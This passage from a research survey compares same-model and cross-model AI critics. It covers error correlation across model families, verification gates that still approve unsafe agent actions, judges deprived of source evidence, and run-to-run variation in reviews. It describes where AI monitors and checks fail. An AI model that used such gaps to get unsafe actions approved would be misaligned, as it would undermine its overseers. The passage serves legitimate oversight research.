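Having the same developer did not predict shared errors well in either study. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. Kohli's panel had only two same-family pairs, too few to measure the effect of family precisely. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between strong judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

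Using a different model at all can matter more than using one from a different family. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. Whether the two models came from the same family made no clear difference. By the formula, two answers from one model were worth 1.05 independent answers, and one answer from each of two models was worth 1.26.

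Model family seems to matter more in some tasks. In *FORUM* (2026), where models had to locate an object in an image from a description, errors correlated at 0.63 within families and 0.47 across them. Combining models from different families improved accuracy by 5.4 points over their average, compared with 2.5 points for three Qwen models. The larger gains from cross-family verifiers in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* are consistent with this.

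A team can measure how much two models' errors overlap, instead of guessing from the models' names, by comparing their verdicts on items with ground truth. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) did this for claims checked against fixed evidence. A Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than the large and small Qwen judges did. A second stage improved results by 10.0 points where its errors overlapped least with those of the judge it replaced, and by 3.0 points where they overlapped most. With only six arrangements and two judges, this pattern is only suggestive.

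### What a second model still notices

A second model can still help when its errors partly overlap with the generator's. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested a way to use a second model that takes little compute. They had the second model read the generator's answer without generating any text, and measured the answer's perplexity under that model.

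On multiple-choice questions, this signal predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. When a generator is confidently wrong, a second model may still assign its answer a low probability. In one pairing of similar-sized models, OLMo-7B's own uncertainty scored 0.50, no better than chance, while Qwen-7B's perplexity scored 0.90.

The advantage did not hold on general knowledge questions with a supporting text, where Llama-3-8B's perplexity for its own answers predicted its errors better than Qwen-7B's perplexity for those answers did (0.89 against 0.77). A model from the same family could also provide the signal, as Qwen-7B reached 0.84 when it read answers by the much smaller Qwen-0.5B. The experiment is good evidence that a different model can add information, but not that the model must come from another developer. The largest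 models tested had only about 8 billion parameters, and the experiment compared the second model with the generator's uncertainty, not with the generator explicitly asked to review its answer.

Even when at least one model in a group answers correctly, the majority may be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. The majority was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. A critic that can veto an answer avoids this problem but raises more false alarms.

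*Viva La Vida* (2026) used such a veto in a search for mathematical proofs. On three of twelve occasions, a Gemini verifier approved an attempt to settle an open problem and a GPT verifier rejected it. The paper credits the disagreement between models with stopping these attempts, but no verifier other than Gemini approved anything, so the GPT verifier alone would have stopped all three. The result is clearer evidence of the danger of relying on one lenient critic than of a benefit from combining two.

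### A different model or different evidence

Two models can also make the same error because they read the same faulty or incomplete information. If a database supplies an outdated figure, a GPT critic and a Claude critic may both approve an answer based on it, even if their training has nothing in common.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, varied the model and the evidence separately. Agents proposed actions in simulated computer systems, such as changing a database's structure. An action was safe only under certain conditions, and the agent's information about those conditions could be out of date. For instance, someone might have withdrawn approval for the change after the agent's copy of the records was made.

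Two checks had to approve each action. The small model Qwen3-4B always did the first check, reading a copy from the same source as the agent's information. The second check used either Qwen3-4B or Phi-4-mini, and either the same source or an independently updated one. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that both checks approved.

| Model for the second check | Same source | Independent source |
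|---|---|---|
| Same model (Qwen3-4B) | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model (Phi-4-mini) | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced false approvals by 40.9 points, compared with 11.3 points for changing the model. The gain from changing the model may not come from different errors, because Phi-4-mini was a stricter critic. With the shared source, it rejected 31 percent of safe actions, while Qwen3-4B rejected 12 percent.

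The benchmark's design favours independent sources, because outdated information caused many of the unsafe actions. When every source was out of date, the two different models with different sources still approved 41.4 percent of unsafe actions. For a coding team, an independent source might be a test run or the user's original requirements.

Information missing from a judge's input can matter more than the choice of judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found no fault with it in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

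Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, whose prices differed at least tenfold, on a collection of claims with source texts. Without the source, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, little better than guessing. With the source, it was between 0.775 and 0.795, so the worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it.

Giving the judges more material did not always help. For news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the source article removed most of the precision gained from the article. The most relevant 11 percent of the source preserved 98 percent of the judges' recall.

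Feedback from a judge that had not seen the task could make outputs worse. In one test, a system's first drafts met 84 percent of their written requirements. That share fell to 70 percent after the system revised the drafts using such a judge's feedback, but rose to 87 percent when it was told to revise without any feedback. A judge from another model family also made outputs worse when it had not seen the task.

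Better evidence helps a critic little if it cannot interpret that evidence. Zheng and colleagues repeated their comparison with questions about financial tables, some of which they had corrupted. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Qwen3-4B approved 17 percent of the wrong answers when given the corrupted table and 20 percent when given the correct one.

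## Same-model and cross-model review compared

A team that replaces a same-model critic with another company's model usually hopes for different blind spots, but the new critic may also be better or worse at the task, stricter or more lenient, and familiar with different facts. These other differences complicate any test of a different critic. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with unsafe actions, Phi-4-mini approved fewer unsafe actions than Qwen3-4B, but it also rejected more safe ones.

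Ability is the most obvious confound when comparing same-model and cross-model review. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* compared 21 models and found that those that solved more problems also tended to judge solutions more accurately, both their own and other models'. A strong critic should therefore help a weak generator even if the two share many errors.

Switching to a different model for review often changes the tools as well, because developers tend to run each model in its maker's software. OpenAI reports that its code reviewer found more bugs, and that more of its comments were correct, when it could search the whole repository and run code. A same-model critic can also benefit from extra information. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a critic that uses the same model as the generator but sees several attempts at the same task. Where the attempts differ, the critic can look up a source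 or redo a calculation. The generator has the same tools, but it may not notice what needs checking when it works from a single attempt.

Testing two models in all four pairings of generator and critic, much like the crossed design for comparing prompts, can separate the effect of the critic's ability from the effect of using the same model in both roles.

### Claude and GPT review each other's programs

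Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared same-model and cross-model review in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Both models wrote Python programs for 116 medium and hard tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming contest problems. The critic saw the task and the draft but could not run any code. It had to return either the original draft or a complete corrected program, and hidden tests checked whether it worked.

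| Generator | Critic | Programs that passed | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | none | 91.4% | – | – |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| GPT | none | 71.6% | – | – |
| GPT | GPT | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |

Claude was the better critic of both GPT's drafts and its own. A team that tested only GPT's drafts would therefore conclude that a different model makes the better critic, while a team that tested only Claude's would conclude the opposite. Both gains for GPT's drafts were statistically significant, as was the loss when GPT reviewed Claude's.

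A simple calculation separates the two effects. Xiang and colleagues do not make it, and nobody has tested its results for significance:

advantage of Claude as critic = (91.4 + 89.7) ÷ 2 − (82.8 + 84.5) ÷ 2 = 6.9 points

advantage of same-model pairs = (91.4 + 84.5) ÷ 2 − (82.8 + 89.7) ÷ 2 = 1.7 points

The stronger critic improved results by about 6.9 points. Same-model pairs did 1.7 points better than cross-model pairs, but that is only 4 programs out of 232 and could easily be chance. The experiment provides no evidence that using a different model helps in itself.

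The same calculation for the generators gives a difference of zero. After review, 202 of 232 programs passed for each generator, although Claude's and GPT's unreviewed drafts were almost 20 points apart. The critics may have been solving the tasks themselves as much as checking the drafts. Claude's review raised the pass rate of GPT's drafts to 89.7 percent, but Claude reached 91.4 percent when it wrote the programs from scratch, so it could have achieved most of that gain by ignoring the drafts. This doesn't explain why GPT's pass rate rose from 71.6 to 84.5 percent when it reviewed its own drafts.

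The pass rate therefore reflects both how well the critic finds errors and how well it repairs them. A critic can find a real bug and replace it with another, or rewrite a program that had no bug. In one case, GPT replaced Claude's working program with a different algorithm that failed the tests. If GPT had only written comments, the working program would have stayed unchanged. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the critic to decide whether to intervene before it writes any code.

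Some repairs had little to do with programming. One GPT draft failed only because formatting marks around the code kept the test program from reading it, and Claude fixed it by removing them. If this happened often, the gains for GPT's drafts overstate how many programming errors the critics noticed.

Claude took an average of 86 seconds to write a draft and GPT took 39, so Claude may already have corrected the errors it could find while drafting, which would explain why reviewing its own work gained nothing. For these tasks, a team with access to both models would have done best to have Claude write the program and skip the review. Slightly more programs passed that way than with a GPT draft and a Claude review, and each task cost 23 cents instead of 44.

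### Finding errors without repairing them

Greptile, a company that sells automated code review, tested the same two models but measured only the bugs they found. It ran the review commands of Codex and Claude Code three times on each pull request and compared their comments with about 1,500 ground-truth comments. The models found between 50.5 and 62.0 percent of the serious bugs, and each found more in the other's code than in its own.

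Each comparison keeps the critic the same, so differences in critics' ability cannot explain the result. Differences in how hard the code was to review cannot explain it either, because both critics would then have found more bugs in the same model's code. The result is therefore better evidence of own-error acceptance than changing only the critic would provide. Someone else still needs to replicate it, because Greptile has a commercial interest in showing that coding agents shouldn't review their own work, and it used a language model to match the comments.

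Greptile's result is compatible with that of Xiang and colleagues. GPT may notice more bugs in Claude's code than Claude does and still break more programs when it has to rewrite them. Greptile's measure also does not count false alarms.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, separated the steps differently. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote solutions to 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and different critics accepted or rejected those same solutions. After a rejection, Gemini received the critique and revised its answer once, so Gemini made all the repairs, whichever model was the critic.

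| Critic | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (same model) | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

Gemini rejected far more of its own wrong answers than gpt-oss-20b did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models were more likely to accept their own errors. But it also rejected a third of its right answers. The two critics had almost the same balanced accuracy, at 75 and 77 percent, so they differed mainly in strictness. Judged by false acceptance rate alone, Gemini would have looked like a much better critic.

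Gemini's strictness did little damage because it kept its answer after 15 of its 18 false rejections. The other 3 answers became wrong. When a critic correctly rejected an answer, Gemini fixed it in 12 of 27 cases with gpt-oss-20b's critique and in 9 of 41 with its own. The critiques from gpt-oss-20b may have been more useful, or it may have rejected mostly answers that were easy to fix.

The outside critic's gain over no review was significant, but its 6-point lead over self-review was not (p = 0.238). The provider cut off 16 percent of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances, so that critic might reject more wrong answers than the table shows. gpt-oss-20b also differs from Gemini in both family and ability, so even a significant lead would not show which difference mattered.

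### Planted errors in code and documents

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song extended the planted-error experiment from *Cross-Context Review* to critics from other companies. Song reused the 30 pieces by Claude Opus 4.6 (ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and their 150 planted errors. The reviewers were Claude itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each piece was reviewed three times under each of ten conditions, for a total of 900 review sessions.

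Song again compared the critics by F1. In its formula, recall is the share of planted errors found and precision is the share of reports that matched one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either recall or precision is low, so a critic can't raise it much by reporting everything or only the most obvious error. A critic with 40 percent recall and 30 percent precision has an F1 of 34 percent. The table shows averages over sessions for the conditions in which every critic worked in a fresh context and saw only the output.

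| Critic | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (same model) | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

None of the outside critics' F1 scores differed significantly from Claude's. GPT-5.4 found more errors but also raised more false alarms. With only 30 pieces of work, a real difference of a few points could easily go undetected.

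One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 errors (56.7 percent), significantly more than the 64 (42.7 percent) found by two Claude reviews. However, the GPT-5.4 review alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 pieces with complete records, the mixed pair found 56.6 percent of the errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4 percent, a difference of 4.1 points that was not significant (95 percent interval −2.1 to 10.3).

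The mixed pair therefore benefited from GPT-5.4's ability, though probably not from that alone. Its detection rate was about 9 points higher than the average of the two unmixed pairs, and differences in ability largely cancel in that comparison. Song neither makes this calculation nor tests the difference. The mixed pair found less than the 64 percent of errors expected if its two critics had worked independently, so their findings overlapped more than chance would predict. For a team that can run two reviews, the relevant comparison is between the mixed pair and two reviews by its best critic, and the mixed pair's benefit over that alternative remains uncertain.

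The better critic also depended on the material. On programs, Claude's F1 was 40.7 percent and GPT-5.4's was 29.8 percent under the same prompt. On tutorials, the order reversed, and Claude scored 24.5 percent while GPT-5.4 scored 40.7 percent. All six cross-model conditions also beat all four same-model conditions on tutorials. Song suggests that Claude may understand the structure of its own code better than another model does, but did not test this explanation or whether the reversal was statistically significant.

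The mismatch between Claude's English reviews and the Korean scoring keywords may have contributed to the reversal. Language matters less for code, where a matching line number is enough for credit. But language cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude's reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean and also scored low on tutorials.

Outside critics also raised false alarms because they lacked knowledge that the generator had. Song attributes 187 of their 1,995 false alarms to such gaps. In 136 of these cases, the critic treated a real feature or tool as nonexistent. For instance, a model trained before the release of a software library may flag a correct reference to it as made up. Song sorted the false alarms by keyword and did not check the results by hand, so the share is a rough estimate.

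The paper reports several limitations. One generator produced all the work and also planted the errors. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output, so nobody can verify them. Nobody checked the matching program by hand. It can credit a comment that names the right line but the wrong problem, and it counts a comment about a real but unplanted error as a false alarm.

Planted errors also do not test the main worry about same-model review, because Claude inserted them on instruction and most probably do not reflect anything it has learned wrongly. Song made a similar comparison using published data in which older models checked natural mistakes. A mixed pair of reviews found 0.5 points more wrong answers than two same-model reviews, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2.

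### Running the same model twice

Another review nearly always finds something new, even from the same model, because a model's output varies from run to run. In Song's experiment, three fresh-context runs of Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Before a team attributes a second model's new findings to that model's different perspective, the team needs to know what a second run of the first model would have found.

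*The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran the same bug search ten times on Pillow, a Python image library. Each run reported between 125 and 147 suspicious places in the code. Together the runs reported 243, of which only 56 appeared in all ten. A second run added 32 places on average, and a third added 18. If a team used a different model for the second search and found 32 new places, it would have gained no more than it could expect from repeating the search with the same model.

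The size of this baseline depends on what the team counts. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), several models each scanned the same JavaScript code five times. Among the known vulnerabilities that a model found at least once, 85 percent appeared in all five scans, while about half of its other reports appeared in only one. A repeat run would therefore add few known vulnerabilities but many unconfirmed reports.

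In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) withdrew a result partly because of run-to-run variation. Kwon had built a review system in which Codex and a Gemini model examined the same code. The system reviewed eight files with planted defects three times each, for 24 runs. In one version, each model then saw the other's findings and revised its own list. This version found the planted defect in 18 runs, compared with 14 for a version with only one round. Kwon initially thought the models did better because they saw each other's findings.

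A control version gave each model a second round without showing it the other's list, and the models found the defect in 22 runs. Kwon therefore withdrew the explanation. A second look might still have helped by itself, since the gap between 22 and 14 runs appeared significant (p = 0.017), but that result did not hold up either.

All three versions used identical prompts in the first round, but that round found the defect in 14, 15 and 20 runs. So 6 runs of the 8-run gap between the control and the one-round version existed before the second look. The second look found the defect in 3 more runs in one version and 2 more in the other, and lost it in none. The first-round difference was therefore larger than the effect of the second look, though it may not have been entirely due to chance, because Kwon did not record every model setting.

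The p-value was also too small, because its calculation assumed that the 24 runs were independent. In most cases, a version found a file's defect in all three runs or in none, so the repeats added little information. If each file counts once, the control did better on five files, worse on none and equally well on three. If neither version were really better, the probability that the same one would come out ahead on all five files is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Kwon estimates that a conclusive test would need 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the effect, and that more runs on the same eight would not help.

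Kwon also had Codex and a Claude Opus model review the same code change, and each found problems that the other missed. Kwon did not take this as proof that both models were needed, since neither had reviewed the change twice and Claude also had a larger budget and permission to run code. Teams often do draw that conclusion from such results.

The same baseline helps measure how varied a panel is. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) asked models about short cases with no single correct answer. The answers from sixteen models were equivalent to 1.69 distinct ones, while sixteen answers from one model were equivalent to 1.43 on average. The single-model figure is somewhat too high because the order of the options varied more between those answers, so the panel's real advantage is probably larger than the measured difference of 0.26.

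If the critic rewrites the output, as in the programming experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the appropriate baseline is a new attempt that does not see the first one. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small models wrote more working programs by starting over than by repairing their old ones on the same budget. For the smallest models, feedback from tests made the results worse. But a new attempt only helps if the team can tell which program works. Otherwise, GPT's second attempt would pass about as often as its first, 71.6 percent of the time.

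### Matching critics by ability

A repeat run controls for the extra review but not for the ability of an outside critic. Shu (2026) nearly published a false conclusion for this reason in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*. GPT-4o-mini solved each of 190 mathematics problems seven times, and the majority vote decided the answer. Shu then replaced one of the seven votes and measured the effect on problems decided four to three, the only ones a single vote could change.

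A vote from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on these problems by 24.2 points, while an extra vote from GPT-4o-mini changed nothing. But DeepSeek was right on 86 percent of all the problems, compared with 64 percent for GPT-4o-mini's individual answers, so the gain isn't clear evidence for using a different model. When Shu reversed the roles, a vote from GPT-4o-mini lowered the accuracy of a DeepSeek panel by 11.2 points.

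Shu also tried two models with nearly equal accuracy on programming tasks, Kimi-K2.7-Code (88 percent) and GPT-4.1-mini (87 percent). A vote from GPT-4.1-mini lowered the Kimi panel's accuracy on the close cases by 24.5 points, because GPT-4.1-mini was right on only 36 percent of them. With 14 close cases from nine tasks, this is weak evidence about these models, but it shows that two critics matched on overall accuracy can still differ on the cases where the generator needs help.

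Shu also made an artificial critic by randomly changing some of a strong model's correct votes to wrong ones until its overall accuracy matched the panel's. Its votes still raised accuracy on the close cases by 11.5 points, because the added errors did not cluster on the hard problems as a real model's errors do.

These experiments counted each vote as right or wrong, which requires an answer key. In practice, a program counts the votes for each answer, and a wrong answer from a weak model often differs from all the others, so it does little harm. When Shu recounted the mathematics votes this way, the loss from GPT-4o-mini's vote shrank from 11.2 points to 0.9 and was no longer significant. The gain from DeepSeek's vote was still 15.0 points.

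Changing the critic model does not always make a difference. *RubricRefine* (2026) had GPT-4.1 write calls to software tools, which a critic checked before they ran. The task success rate was 85.2 percent with GPT-4.1 as its own critic and 86.1 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, using the same prompts and settings. The Claude version was run only three times, so the true difference could be several points in either direction.

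Testing the same critic on different generators avoids the need to find critics of equal ability. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) measured how well models find errors in reasoning about sound recordings, and compared each critic's results on its own reasoning with its results on other models' reasoning. Most of the stronger critics did worse on their own reasoning, while two small models, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, did better. The stronger critics may have done worse because a strong model's errors are harder for any critic to find. Ruling that out would require results from other critics of similar ability on the same model's reasoning.
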